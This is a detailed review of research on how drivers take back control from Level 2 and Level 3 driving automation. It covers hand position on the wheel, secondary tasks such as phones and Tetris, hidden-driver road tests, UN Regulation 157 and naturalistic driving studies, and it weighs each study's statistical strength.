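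All but one of the drivers who crashed were looking at the road for the last two seconds before the crash, so watching the road did not prevent these crashes either. Some of those who crashed never moved their hands to the wheel. All 21 said afterwards that they had highly trusted the car to handle the situation, although having just crashed may have influenced their answers. An earlier analysis of the same drivers found that most of those who crashed had expected the car to act.

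Drivers first glimpsed the object over a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it, and half of them had visibly reacted with more than seven seconds left. With that much time, a third of a second spent reaching for the wheel would make little difference. A hazard that appeared without an earlier glimpse would be a stricter test of whether the reaching time matters.

A test of a production car also shows that keeping hands on the wheel does not guarantee that a driver will avoid a collision. In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich had 39 people drive a Tesla Model 3 on a German test track. Twenty used Autopilot, which required their hands on the wheel, and 19 drove manually. They followed another car at up to 60 km/h for half an hour, until it swerved and exposed a stationary target. Three of the Autopilot drivers and none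 of the manual drivers hit the target, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The average minimum time to collision was 1.3 seconds with Autopilot and 3.8 seconds without it. Part of this gap may come from following distance, since Autopilot was on its closest setting and manual drivers chose their own distance. Wiggerich had no hands-off group, so the experiment cannot show whether drivers with their hands off the wheel would have done even worse.

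### Drivers who did nothing

Apart from the result of Hussain and colleagues, the strongest support for keeping a hand on the wheel comes from a Dutch desktop simulator experiment. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) divided 91 students into seven groups, mainly to test systems that take over from a distracted driver. Two groups of 13 supervised Level 2 automation at 70 km/h, one with a hand on the wheel and one with hands off.

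Both groups did an easy visual n-back task throughout. A number appeared on a laptop beside the driving screen, and after it disappeared, participants had to enter it with a mouse, so both groups used one hand for the task. After about a minute, a fallen tree came into view, and participants had five seconds to respond. About a minute later, a stalled motorcycle came into view, and they had two seconds. The automation gave no warning and would have hit both obstacles.

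| Drivers who made no response | Hand on the wheel | Hands off |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen tree | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Stalled motorcycle | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |

If hand position made no difference, a split as uneven as the one in the first row would occur by chance in only about 1 in 200 experiments. The eye tracker classed both groups as distracted about three quarters of the time, so the hands-off drivers had not been looking away more. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel reminds people that they are still responsible for driving and prepares them to steer. All 11 hand-on drivers who responded to the tree did so by steering alone.

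Confusion about the rules could produce the same result. Someone told to keep their hands off the wheel may hesitate to grab it, and Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been unsure which responses they were allowed to make. Hitting the tree would have resolved that uncertainty, which would explain why the groups did equally well a minute later, even though the motorcycle left them less time. The improvement could also have come from learning that the automation could fail. Drivers on real roads rarely get to practise, so the first hazard is the more relevant one, but the experimental drive lasted under three minutes and gave participants little time to learn what they were allowed to do.

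### Attentive drivers in real traffic

In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues measured for BMW how fast drivers responded when their hands were free and nothing was distracting them. On a motorway in Phoenix, Arizona, a safety driver in the passenger seat triggered two steering errors that made the car drift towards the hard shoulder. The first came with an urgent takeover request and the second without any warning. Twenty people took part, and video was available for 18 of them.

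Reaction times ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 13 to 45 metres. Drivers reacted reliably faster with the warning. The drift without a warning came second, when practice should have helped drivers, so the comparison may understate the warning's benefit.

Drivers started steering almost as soon as they touched the steering wheel. All of them steered back into the lane, although several let one of the car's wheels cross the line first. Some reacted so strongly that the safety driver helped steady the car. In interviews afterwards, some said they had not been responsible for the driving, but they had grabbed the steering wheel as fast as the others.

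These results are close to a best case. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive and the surrounding road was clear, and the researchers did not allow secondary tasks. The experiment also had no hands-on group for comparison. It shows that attentive drivers with their hands off the wheel can correct a sudden drift within about a second and a half, but it did not test how someone reading a message would cope.

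### Why the results clash

| Experiment | Event | Gaze warnings | Task | Effect of hands off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and colleagues | Silent drift | – | – | Steering 4.8 s later |
| fka, fourth study | Silent drift | Hands-off group only | Reading, spoken answers | 0.14 s later, possibly chance |
| fka, fourth study | Lane end with request | Hands-off group only | Reading, spoken answers | About 0.2 s later among those who waited for the request |
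| fka, first study | Broken-down car, no request | Hands-off group only | Reading, typed answers | No reliable difference |
| Pipkorn and colleagues | Obstacle, no request | Both groups | None set | No reliable difference |
| Cabrall and colleagues | Obstacle, no request | Neither group | Visual n-back with a mouse | More drivers did nothing at the first hazard |

Gaze monitoring accounts for part of the pattern. Hands-off drivers who received gaze warnings did about as well as hands-on drivers, while those in the Dutch simulator, who received none, did much worse at first. In fka's fourth study, the warnings did not increase the total time drivers spent looking at the road. They may still have helped by breaking up long glances away from the road, since a driver who looks away ten times for one second each is less likely to miss the start of a drift than one who looks away once for ten seconds.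 Gaze warnings could explain the 4.8-second gap only if the hands-off drivers in that experiment received none.

Whether the car warns the driver also matters. In earlier experiments reviewed by fka, which used takeover requests but no gaze monitoring, hands-off drivers were only slightly slower, and the roughly 0.3 seconds it takes to reach the wheel is enough to explain the difference. Larger delays are more plausible when the automation fails without warning, because drivers have to notice the failure themselves. However, the car also drifted without warning in fka's own experiment, so the lack of a request cannot by itself explain the conflicting results.

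Failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. Mole, Pekkanen and Sheppard (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that drivers' response times to steering failures depend on how severe the failure is and on the driver's cognitive load. In the German project, drivers intervened after 4.4 seconds in the fast drift and 8.0 seconds in the slow one, a gap almost as wide as the one that Hussain and colleagues found between hand positions. In fka's data, the difference between the hands-on and hands-off groups was no larger in the slow drift than in the fast one, even though a slow drift might give a hand on the wheel more time to help.

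The required response also matters, because drivers need their hands to correct a drift but not to brake. However, this does not explain why the Swedish drivers were unaffected, since only 6 of the 76 braked.

Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras and colleagues, in which drivers who ignored warnings to look at the road had to put their hands back on the wheel. They then coped better with a silent lane drift. Taken with the other results, this suggests that a hand on the wheel helps most when the steering goes wrong and the driver is not looking. The main evidence against this is fka's fourth study, but many of its supposedly hands-off drivers were holding the wheel.

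### How hands-off driving could do harm

The simplest disadvantage is the time needed to reach the wheel, which is short. Researchers have measured this disadvantage better than any other. In Phoenix, the quickest drivers noticed the drift, moved their hands and began to steer in under half a second. A delay of 0.3 seconds could still matter in a sharp swerve, but the simulator and test-track comparisons were too imprecise to detect a delay that short.

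A driver with hands off also loses the feel of the wheel. If the automation steers wrongly, the wheel may turn under the driver's hands before the car has visibly left its path. Suppose the error accelerates the car sideways at a constant rate *a*. The time until it has moved a distance *d* is

*t* = √(2*d*/*a*).

A driver might notice by eye that the car has moved 30 centimetres sideways, which takes 1.7 seconds at 0.2 m/s² and 3.5 seconds at 0.05 m/s². A driver who feels the error at once therefore gains more time when the error is gentle, although a gentle error also moves the wheel less. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that an abrupt error might trigger a reflex to steer back.

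None of these experiments separately tested the effect of feeling the steering through the wheel. That would require a wheel that stays still while the automation steers, so that drivers could hold it without feeling the steering. This feedback can hardly explain the Dutch result, because the automation was following its intended path when it met the tree and the desktop wheel lacked realistic resistance. It could explain some of the advantage that Hussain and colleagues found when the car drifted.

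Posture may also matter. A driver who has folded their hands behind their head or twisted towards the passenger has further to reach than one whose hands are in their lap. In the German project's road test, drivers mostly kept their hands on their laps or near the wheel. In its fourth simulator study, hands-off drivers tended to move their hands closer to the wheel when they saw the lane end coming. A silent failure gives drivers less chance to do this. No study here assigned drivers to different resting positions, so none measured the effect of a poor one.

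Hands-off driving also leaves both hands free to handle a phone. After fka's first study, drivers rated how often they would do this while using the system they had just tried. On a six-point scale, the median was 3 in the hands-off group and 1 in the hands-on group, though answers varied widely. The study did not test the effects of handling a phone. Its own task needed only one hand, and the hands-on group completed more of it (71 items compared with 63), probably because their car did not warn them about long glances at the tablet. Requiring a hand on the wheel leaves the other hand free, and without gaze monitoring it does little to stop people reading.

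Hands-off driving might also change what drivers think their job is. In both German studies, the hands-off group trusted the automation more than the hands-on group (3.9 versus 3.4 and 3.7 versus 3.4 on five-point scales). This extra trust could be a hidden risk, because trust was the main difference between the Swedish drivers who crashed and those who did not. But the German hands-off groups did not intervene later than the hands-on groups, and a hands-on rule did not make the Swedish drivers less trusting. Twenty of the 30 drivers with the rule reported high trust, compared with 26 of the 46 without it.

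### The untested combination

No published experiment appears to have varied both the position of the hands and the type of task. The claim that motor tasks are especially harmful in hands-off driving is therefore based on combining separate results. In Level 3 simulator experiments, holding a tablet delayed steering after a takeover request by about half a second. In some Level 2 experiments, drivers with their hands off the wheel missed silent failures or noticed them late. Neither result shows that the two problems make each other worse.

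To test this, researchers would need four groups facing the same silent drift. Two would keep one hand on the wheel, with the other hand either empty or holding a phone. The remaining two would keep both hands off, again with or without a phone. The phone would show the same text that the empty-handed groups read on a mounted screen beside it, so that everyone's eyes had the same work to do. The special harm would then be

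(phone − no phone, hands off) − (phone − no phone, one hand on).

If holding a phone delayed takeover by 0.8 seconds with hands off the wheel and by 0.3 seconds with one hand on it, for example, the extra delay from driving hands-off would be half a second. If the delay were the same in both cases, holding a phone would be no worse with hands off the wheel than with one hand on it. Adding groups with a spoken task would show whether cognitive tasks have a different effect.

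Such an experiment would have to be large. Steering times in fka's fast drift had a standard deviation of about 0.8 seconds. With that much variation, researchers would need about 40 drivers in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-second difference between them. To have the same chance of detecting a half-second difference between two such differences, they would need about 80 drivers in each of the four groups, or some 330 people in all. Testing each person several times would reduce the number, but drivers quickly learn to expect a failure, as the students in the Dutch simulator did after encountering one fallen tree.

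## Road tests with a hidden driver

People in a driving simulator know that nobody can get hurt, so they may behave differently than they would on a motorway. For years, researchers who wanted to test takeovers in real cars could not buy a Level 3 car, so many of them used the Wizard-of-Oz method. A hidden person drives while the participant sits in the driver's seat and believes that the car is automated. The Swedish test-track experiment on hands and crashes used this method.

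Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, describe a typical vehicle, a Volkswagen Caddy with a second set of controls in the back, behind a tinted window that only the hidden driver can see through. The participant switches the automation on and off with a button on the steering wheel. After the drives, the researchers asked participants how they thought the automation worked, and nobody suspected a second driver.

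### What the method gains and loses

*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis based on four hidden-driver experiments, compares the method with simulators. In a real car, drivers feel the motion and face a real risk. Simulators can get the direction of a difference right but often get its size wrong. For example, a simulator might correctly show that holding a tablet delays steering, but measure a half-second delay when the delay on a real road would be shorter or longer.

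The method's main drawback is that researchers can't stage a near-crash in public traffic. They can on a closed track, but only with soft obstacles such as balloon cars and traffic cones, and with a hidden driver who is able to prevent a collision. One of Shi and Bengler's participants would have hit a balloon car if the hidden driver had not intervened. Their drives needed three staff for each participant, which helps to explain why samples in this field are small. A skilled human driver can't easily imitate the odd errors of real software, so the method suits announced takeovers better than silent failures.

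Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues reversed the seating in a November 2024 study, *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Eight Dutch driving assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a live video of the road, while a professional drove from the front through real traffic jams. The assessors kept watching the traffic and made 43 takeovers without any request. The team concludes that this makes the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 less clear. But the assessors had been told to monitor the system and had no secondary task, so their vigilance is weak evidence of how ordinary drivers would use a Level 3 car. Because the wheel was a dummy, the set-up also can't measure how well people drive after a takeover.

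### Full hands and turned bodies on the motorway

In 2017, Claus Marberger and colleagues reported a hidden-driver test of a "highway pilot" in non-critical situations on public roads. Jarosch and colleagues give the average times. Drivers searching for a shape in a closed bag on the back seat took over after 5.1 seconds, compared with about 3 to 3.6 seconds in conditions where drivers did not turn round. Most of those searching the bag had to get back into a driving position first. Drivers holding a printed magazine switched off the automation after 5.0 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for those playing Tetris on a mounted touchscreen.

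The bag task and Tetris both occupied drivers' eyes and hands, but only the bag task made them turn round. Tetris players were much faster, so turning round and pulling a hand out of the bag probably account for most of the delay. The magazine result is harder to interpret. Jarosch and colleagues attribute the 1.5 seconds to the occupied hands, assuming that reading and Tetris are similarly demanding mentally.

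Marberger's team also compared drivers playing Tetris with drivers listening to an audiobook. The Tetris players first looked at the road two seconds later on average, but they were not reliably later to touch the wheel or switch off the automation. Two drivers can therefore have the same takeover time but know very different amounts about the road, which would matter only if something then went wrong.

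*Noncritical State Transitions During Conditionally Automated Driving on German Freeways* (2019), by Wiedemann, Marberger, Frederik Naujoks and colleagues, found the same pattern. The 34 participants did everyday tasks in normal traffic around Stuttgart and were asked to take back control after about 5 or 15 minutes of automated driving. Takeovers took longest after tasks that made people turn away from the road or hold something, and the cars' lane position also varied more shortly after the takeover. Shi and Bengler list the average takeover times as 2.77 to 5.50 seconds. Drivers still mostly rated the situations as "harmless".

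The 2017 report and the later article may describe the same drives, so one may not independently confirm the other. The 2017 report presented first results, the two publications share four authors, and their tasks seem similar.

Takeovers can be stressful even when they are harmless. *Coordination of Takeover Maneuvers in Highly Automated Driving Considering Driver Availability* describes another hidden-driver experiment. Participants reacted only slightly more slowly after secondary tasks, but their stress rose clearly after takeovers.

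### Tetris, a film and a typed summary

Shi and Bengler tested the prediction from task-switching research that drivers take over faster after a task that resembles driving. They ran the experiment in February 2020 on a two-kilometre oval near Aachen, built to look like a three-lane motorway. The 36 participants came from the general public. Half drove by day and half after dark, in rain, fog and snow.

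Each participant followed another car through a simulated traffic jam in three drives of about 15 minutes. They played Tetris on a tablet in one drive, watched a nature documentary on a laptop in another, and read a text and typed a summary on the laptop in the third. Each drive ended when the car ahead accelerated beyond 60 km/h, the supposed system's limit, and the participant's car prompted them to take over.

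The researchers defined similarity by listing what each task demands:

| Demand | Driving | Tetris | Reading and typing | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual information | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Spatial information | yes | yes | no | no |
| Words | no | no | yes | yes |
| Executive control, such as updating memory | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Movement in response | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Timing of the response depends on what happens | yes | yes | no | no |
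| Choice of response depends on what happens | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Average takeover time | – | 5.66 s | 6.84 s | 6.76 s |

The times are for drivers with a recorded takeover after all three tasks. They were reliably shorter after Tetris than after the other two (p = 0.003), as task switching predicts and contrary to multiple resource theory. Reading and typing matches driving in four of the table's seven rows and the film in only one, so task switching also predicts that drivers would take over sooner after typing than after the film, but they did not.

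The equipment could also explain these results. Participants played Tetris on a tablet, while the film and the text were both on the same laptop, and they had to put the device away before driving. A laptop is probably more awkward to put away than a tablet, and that alone could make takeovers fast after Tetris and equally slow after the other two tasks.

The evidence for the advantage of Tetris weakened when Shi and Bengler adjusted for how far people drove each year. The p-value rose to 0.096, although they describe the results as largely unchanged. The effect of the task also varied with annual mileage (p = 0.024), so a single average may not describe both frequent and occasional drivers.

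Shi and Bengler's result and Marberger's each weaken the explanation given for the other. Marberger's Tetris players took back control 1.5 seconds sooner than people holding a magazine, perhaps partly because Tetris is good preparation for driving. Shi and Bengler's Tetris players took back control about 1.1 seconds sooner than people with a laptop, perhaps partly because of what each group was holding. Separating the effects of task and object would require testing Tetris and a text on identical devices, with each task done both on a held device and on a mounted one.

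Darkness added between 0.9 and 1.9 seconds, depending on the task, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). People who drove in the dark may also have been more tired, since their sessions began at 8 p.m.

### Driving after the button press

The tasks did not reliably change how people drove in the 30 seconds after taking over. Peak forward acceleration came closest to a reliable difference (p = 0.085), but it was gentle after all three tasks, at 0.65 m/s² after Tetris, 0.81 after the film and 0.87 after typing.

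The third takeover included a hazard, a balloon car about 175 metres ahead when the request came, or roughly ten seconds away at 60 km/h. The car in front hid it until swerving out of the way at the last moment. Most participants steered round it to the left. Time to collision was longer after Tetris, but with only 24 usable drives the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Shi's dissertation nevertheless concludes that similarity to driving improves both takeover time and time to collision, although the experiment supports only the effect on takeover time. Shi also notes that the approach can rank activities but cannot label any of them as suitable or unsuitable.

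Video from inside the car showed problems that did not appear in the measurements. Of the 28 people whom the researchers could see well enough, 13 did something unsafe in at least one takeover. They moved the seat back into position or switched off the interior light only after they had started driving, or they swerved without looking at the next lane.

One of them, a 27-year-old student, was typing on a laptop in the rain and dark, with the seat pushed back. At the request, the student looked up, put the laptop in a box on the passenger seat, took the wheel with both hands and switched off the automation, 6.21 seconds after the request, but then could not reach the accelerator. With one hand on the wheel and the other pulling the seat forward, the student swerved round the balloon car without checking a mirror.

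This takeover was faster than average for typing, but the driver was still not physically ready when the measured takeover time ended. Takeover time can therefore understate the effect of posture, and hands-on time would have understated it even more.

### Is the road slower than the simulator?

The average times in Shi and Bengler's experiment are two or three times as long as those in many simulator studies, but direct comparisons give no evidence that people take over more slowly on real roads. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and colleagues compared uncritical takeovers in a simulator and in real traffic. According to Jarosch and colleagues, drivers responded significantly faster in real traffic. Christian Gold's team compared responses to a critical scene in a simulator and on a test track, and found about the same response times in both.

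Test tracks also seem a reasonable substitute for public roads. In an experiment by Klamroth and colleagues (2019) that Shi and Bengler cite, takeovers in hidden-driver cars averaged 3.62 seconds on a track and 3.58 seconds in traffic.

The long times are therefore more likely to come from the scenes and the way researchers define the end of a takeover. In most hidden-driver studies, timing stops when the driver presses a button or pulls a lever, whereas in many simulator studies it stops after the first two degrees of steering. The shortest times in Shi and Bengler's list, 1.0 to 1.3 seconds, were measured in a real car that a robot drove on a test track, with timing stopped at the first steering movement.

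Eriksson's result suggests that when nothing is urgent, drivers may take over more slowly in a simulator than on a real road, perhaps because a real road makes them more eager to regain control. Practice may also shorten takeover times. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two road studies in which drivers took over faster on later rides, but Shi and Bengler's participants did not get faster over their three takeovers.

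### Where drivers look after the request

On public roads near Gothenburg, 30 Volvo employees each received four takeover requests in about an hour, after five or six minutes of automated driving each time. They could do whatever they liked while the automation was on. Pipkorn found that all of them switched the automation off within ten seconds of the request, but for up to 15 seconds after it they looked at the road less than during ordinary manual driving. A driver could therefore have been driving manually for several seconds before watching the road normally.

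The position of the car's display may have caused part of this. The request appeared in the instrument cluster, and drivers looked there first in 72 per cent of takeovers. Pipkorn reports that 5 per cent of drivers switched off the automation without glancing ahead. A request shown higher up, near the windscreen, might get drivers to look back at the road sooner. Some glances away from the road ahead may also have been to the mirrors, which a careful driver should check.

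Drivers who were looking at a secondary task when the request came were generally slower at every step than those looking at the road, from the first glance at the instrument cluster to placing a foot on the accelerator. However, drivers chose their own activities, and those who were reading may also have trusted the car more, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of gaze, hand use and temperament.

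Hardly any drivers expected trouble. Within ten seconds of the takeover request, every driver had a foot on the accelerator, but drivers had moved a foot to the brake in only 7 per cent of takeovers.

### Why full hands cost more when nobody hurries

The 1.5-second difference between the magazine and mounted Tetris in Marberger's road test is much larger than the delays caused by occupied hands in the urgent simulator scenes. Urgency explains much of this contrast. Jarosch and colleagues note that when a crash is imminent, everyone has to react in the little time available, so the differences between tasks shrink.

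People also put things away differently when they have time. A driver cruising on an open motorway has good reason to close a magazine and find a place for it before taking the wheel. Some drivers in the 2017 experiment put their tablets away first, which slowed their takeover. Drivers complete the takeover with a button or lever on the steering wheel, so they cannot avoid the delay by braking first, as they can in an emergency.

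In one of Pipkorn's track experiments, drivers took about as long to switch off the automation whether the request to take back control came 9 or 18 seconds before a collision. This seems to contradict the idea that drivers choose to be slow. But another car hid the obstacle, so drivers could not tell how much time they had and may have been equally relaxed in both cases.

To the extent that the delay is a choice, it is less worrying than its size suggests. With ten seconds' notice, the average driver with a magazine still has five seconds left, compared with 6.5 after Tetris. Pipkorn's experiment shows how an early request can absorb the delay altogether. In the nine-second version, the car ahead revealed the obstacle about three seconds before the collision, so

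time left to act = the smaller of 3 and (9 − time to get ready).

A driver who needs 3.5 seconds to get ready has the same three seconds to avoid the obstacle as one who needs 5. Only drivers who need more than six seconds have less time. Nobody in this experiment crashed, whereas 21 of the 76 Swedish drivers who had been supervising the automation crashed in the same scene without a request. If the request and the obstacle had appeared together, any extra time a driver needed because of a magazine would have reduced the time left to steer.

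Slow drivers are more of a concern. Five of Shi and Bengler's 36 participants took longer than ten seconds at least once, and the slowest takeover took 14.6 seconds. The rules for Level 3 require the car to bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds. But these participants had individual instruction and practice beforehand, which buyers of such cars may not get.

The other concern is the part of the delay that drivers can't shorten by hurrying. They can drop a magazine quickly, but turning round from the back seat or sliding a seat forward takes time. To measure this part, researchers could have drivers on a test track read the same text on paper and on a mounted screen, and issue the same takeover request once with an open road ahead and once with a balloon car in view. If the difference in delay between paper and screen shrank from 1.5 seconds to half a second when drivers could see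 the balloon car, drivers would have chosen about a second of the original delay.

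## Drivers' hands, eyes and tasks in cars on sale

In everyday driving, people choose when to pick up a phone, let go of the wheel or switch off the automation, whereas in experiments researchers decide what the driver does and when the car hands back control. Recordings of everyday driving show which tasks people are doing when they take back control, but it is hard to work out how much each task slows them because they choose when to do it and when to take over.

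### What the rules allow

Under UN Regulation 157, the main international rule for Level 3 lane keeping, a car must keep driving for at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it starts bringing itself to a stop, unless it has a serious fault. The rule covers roads such as motorways, where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in 2022 allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes while bringing itself to a safe stop, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues note. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

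Level 2 drivers get no such period, because they are supposed to be watching the road. Hands-free Level 2 cars were on sale in the United States while Germany still prohibited them. According to fka, these cars track the driver's gaze and also have a sensor for hands on the wheel. Newer UN rules allow hands-free Level 2 driving on motorways if the car checks that the driver is paying attention.

Other Level 2 cars still require a hand on the wheel. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British government review of 59 studies, cites a survey of Tesla owners and non-owners in which about a fifth of respondents wrongly thought that drivers could take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on.

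A Level 2 driver is still driving, so the usual bans on handheld phones apply even when the driver is allowed to let go of the wheel. In 2022 the British government proposed letting drivers of self-driving cars watch films on the car's built-in screen but not use a handheld phone. That distinction fits the simulator experiments in which holding a tablet delayed steering. The relevant parts of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 had not taken effect when the Department for Transport published its review in March 2026.

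### Hands and eyes in the carmakers' data

In its project for the German carmakers, fka ran simulator studies and also analysed everyday driving that the companies had already recorded. The data covered about 320 hours with hands-off Level 2 systems, 160 hours with hands-on systems and 130 hours of manual driving. With the hands-off systems, drivers looked slightly more through the windscreen and less at the instruments and centre console than in the other two conditions.

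The type of system only roughly predicted whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. Some drivers with hands-off systems rarely let go of it, while many with hands-on systems drove for long stretches without touching it. Among drivers using hands-off systems, gaze was nearly the same whether or not they had a hand on the wheel. These cars monitored the driver's gaze, so the finding may not apply to cars that don't.

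fka counted 11 close calls (a time to collision under two seconds) with hands-off systems, 38 with hands-on systems and 175 in manual driving, even though the hands-off data covered the most hours. This does not show that letting go of the wheel makes driving safer, because automation keeps a steady distance from the car ahead and people tend to switch it on when traffic is calm. The two kinds of system may also have been used on different roads.

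These recordings could have helped settle whether hands-off drivers take over later. The project team analysed takeover times but could not publish them because of confidentiality agreements with the carmakers.

fka also had ordinary drivers use production hands-on systems and prototype hands-off systems on roads around Munich, and surveyed experienced American users about misuse under different kinds of driver monitoring. From all its data, fka concluded that hands-free driving does not by itself lead people to take up more secondary tasks, provided the car monitors their gaze. The survey is the weakest evidence for this, because people may not remember or admit how often they use a phone.

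### Secondary tasks at Level 2

Researchers who filmed drivers for weeks or months disagree about whether Level 2 automation encourages secondary tasks. In *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) analysed two groups of drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road safety charity. The first group of 30 people drove their own cars for up to a year, covering about 359,000 miles in total. The other 120 people each borrowed a Level 2 car for four weeks, and together they covered about 217,000 miles.

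The team coded short video clips of ordinary driving. For the owners, they matched each clip with automation on to a clip of the same driver with automation off, at a similar speed, time and day of the week. For the borrowers, they sampled clips without matching them.

| Clips showing a secondary task | Level 2 on | Level 2 available but off |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, any task | 58% | 47% |
| Owners, visual-manual task | 32% | 24% |
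| Owners, cognitive task | 17% | 20% |
| Borrowers, any task | 60% | 69% |

Owners did more secondary tasks with Level 2 on than with it off, while borrowers did fewer. Dunn and colleagues suggest that borrowers were still learning to trust an unfamiliar car, while owners had come to rely on theirs. When the team left out five owners who had owned their cars for less than three months, the link between Level 2 and visual or manual tasks became stronger. However, the two groups also differed in their training, their cars and how the team sampled their clips, so experience may not be the only explanation.

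The increase is easy to overstate. The Department for Transport, citing a later paper by Dunn's team, says that experienced drivers were nearly twice as likely to do secondary tasks with the system on. In the 2019 report, the *odds* of a task that used the eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it does not, so they exaggerate differences between common events. For tasks of any kind, the odds were about 1.5 times as high with the system on, but the rate was only 1.2 times as high (58 per cent, compared with 47 per cent with it off).

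Dunn and colleagues also suggest that some owners may have switched the automation on because they wanted to use their phones. Matching clips by time and speed cannot rule this out. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* by telling drivers not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. The 30 drivers, all new to Level 2, commuted around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks in a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac.

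The team coded 297 hours of video, 124 of them with automation on. On days when drivers could choose, they texted more with automation on than when they chose to drive manually. But they did not text reliably more with automation on than on days when they had to drive manually (p = 0.49). Listening to the radio was the only activity more common with automation than in both kinds of manual driving. Drivers also used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, which are also bad times to text. Much of the apparent effect of automation on texting may therefore come from when drivers choose to use it.

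This control day makes the study by Cooper and colleagues the better test of cause and effect, but its results do not refute the findings about owners. With 30 drivers, the study could have missed a modest increase in texting, and two months may be too short for people to become complacent. The participants also knew that cameras were filming them, which may be why they texted unusually little in the first week.

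Use of handheld devices is harder to judge. Dunn and colleagues had a separate category for tasks that occupied a hand but not the eyes, such as holding a phone or smoking. These rose from 5 to 11 per cent of owners' clips when only adaptive cruise control was on, but each condition had only 133 clips, so the rise was from about 7 clips to 15. Cooper and colleagues coded eating, drinking, reaching for things and touching one's face as fidgeting. A driver holding a coffee cup therefore did not count as doing a secondary task, although a cup could delay a steering takeover more than a phone in a holder would.

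### What the cameras miss

Coders watching video can identify cognitive tasks only by outward signs, such as talking to a passenger or on a hands-free phone. A driver silently planning a meeting looks much like one thinking about the road. Coders recorded a cognitive task in 17 per cent of owners' clips, but this figure covers only tasks with visible signs, so it is a poor measure of how often drivers were thinking about something other than driving.

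*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports the video results for the drivers around Salt Lake City together with their survey answers and results from tests on the road. In the surveys, drivers said that they did more activities unrelated to driving with the automation on, and that they became more comfortable letting their minds wander as they got used to it. The video showed no such general rise in visible tasks compared with the control days. Both results could be accurate if much of the change was mental.

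The road tests partly support this. At first, drivers' behaviour suggested that they paid more attention to the road with the automation on than when driving manually. After six to eight weeks of practice, their behaviour suggested that their attention had declined on the simpler of two stretches of highway, but recordings of their brain activity showed no such decline. Neither measure shows what would have happened if the automation had failed.

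### How drivers respond to warnings

The car's warnings are the closest thing to a takeover request in these recordings. Dunn and colleagues examined 450 steering alerts in the borrowed cars. The alerts sounded when the car detected no steering from the driver or crossed a lane marking. In 119 cases, the driver had no hand on the wheel.

| At a steering alert | No hand on the wheel | At least some fingers on the wheel |
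|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 119 | 331 |
| First visible response, average | 0.99 s | 0.89 s |
| Reached for the wheel | 70% | 15% |
| No visible response | 17% | 38% |

The difference of 0.10 seconds could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.2 seconds, which would rule out an average delay of half a second. The true margin is probably wider, because the test apparently treated repeated alerts to the same driver as independent.

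A glance at the dashboard counted as a response, and many drivers did nothing more, so these are not takeover times. The average also excludes drivers who did nothing. Drivers with their hands on and off the wheel probably got alerts for different reasons, since those with their hands off were more likely to trigger one by failing to steer, and could answer it by touching the wheel. Drivers with their hands off do seem to have noticed the car's warning about as quickly as the others, but a warning is easier to notice than a failure that comes without one.

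Urgency made a much larger difference among the Tesla owners. Their average response time was 0.15 seconds to a collision warning, 0.51 seconds to an urgent alert to take over the steering, and 2.23 seconds to a routine prompt to hold the wheel. People can hardly react to a signal within 0.15 seconds, so many drivers must have noticed the danger before the warning. Drivers ignored 16 per cent of the routine prompts and kept their hands off the wheel.

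Drivers can take such prompts less seriously as they gain experience. In the study by Cooper and colleagues, warnings became more frequent over the weeks, and the drivers who received the most had almost two a minute. Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance to be silenced with a light push on the wheel. All but one of the 30 drivers had a car that monitored the steering wheel rather than the eyes, so the increase probably means that they held the wheel less often or more lightly, and it does not show that they looked at the road less.

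### Ordinary takeovers and rare emergencies

Drivers initiate most takeovers in everyday driving. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of driver-initiated takeovers in Cadillacs with Super Cruise and Teslas with Autopilot, and grouped them by how the car moved afterwards.

Seeing Machines' *Takeover Context Study using Super Cruise and Autopilot*, a summary from the driver-monitoring company that took part in the research, describes several kinds of takeover. In the most common kind, the car continued at highway speed with little change in speed or steering. In another, drivers braked firmly, typically because they were approaching an exit or could see slower traffic ahead. Drivers who accelerated strongly or steered sharply mostly did so after the car had done something unwanted behind a slow vehicle, such as braking hard. Some Autopilot drivers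 turned the wheel about 60 degrees to the right, but no Super Cruise drivers did, possibly because Super Cruise works only on highways.

Drivers who take over to leave at an exit have usually put the phone down and looked up first. The car makes no request from which to time their response, and the recording does not show when they decided to act. Such takeovers show that drivers can plan ahead, but they provide little evidence of how drivers respond when the car interrupts them in the middle of a message. The sample was also small and entirely male.

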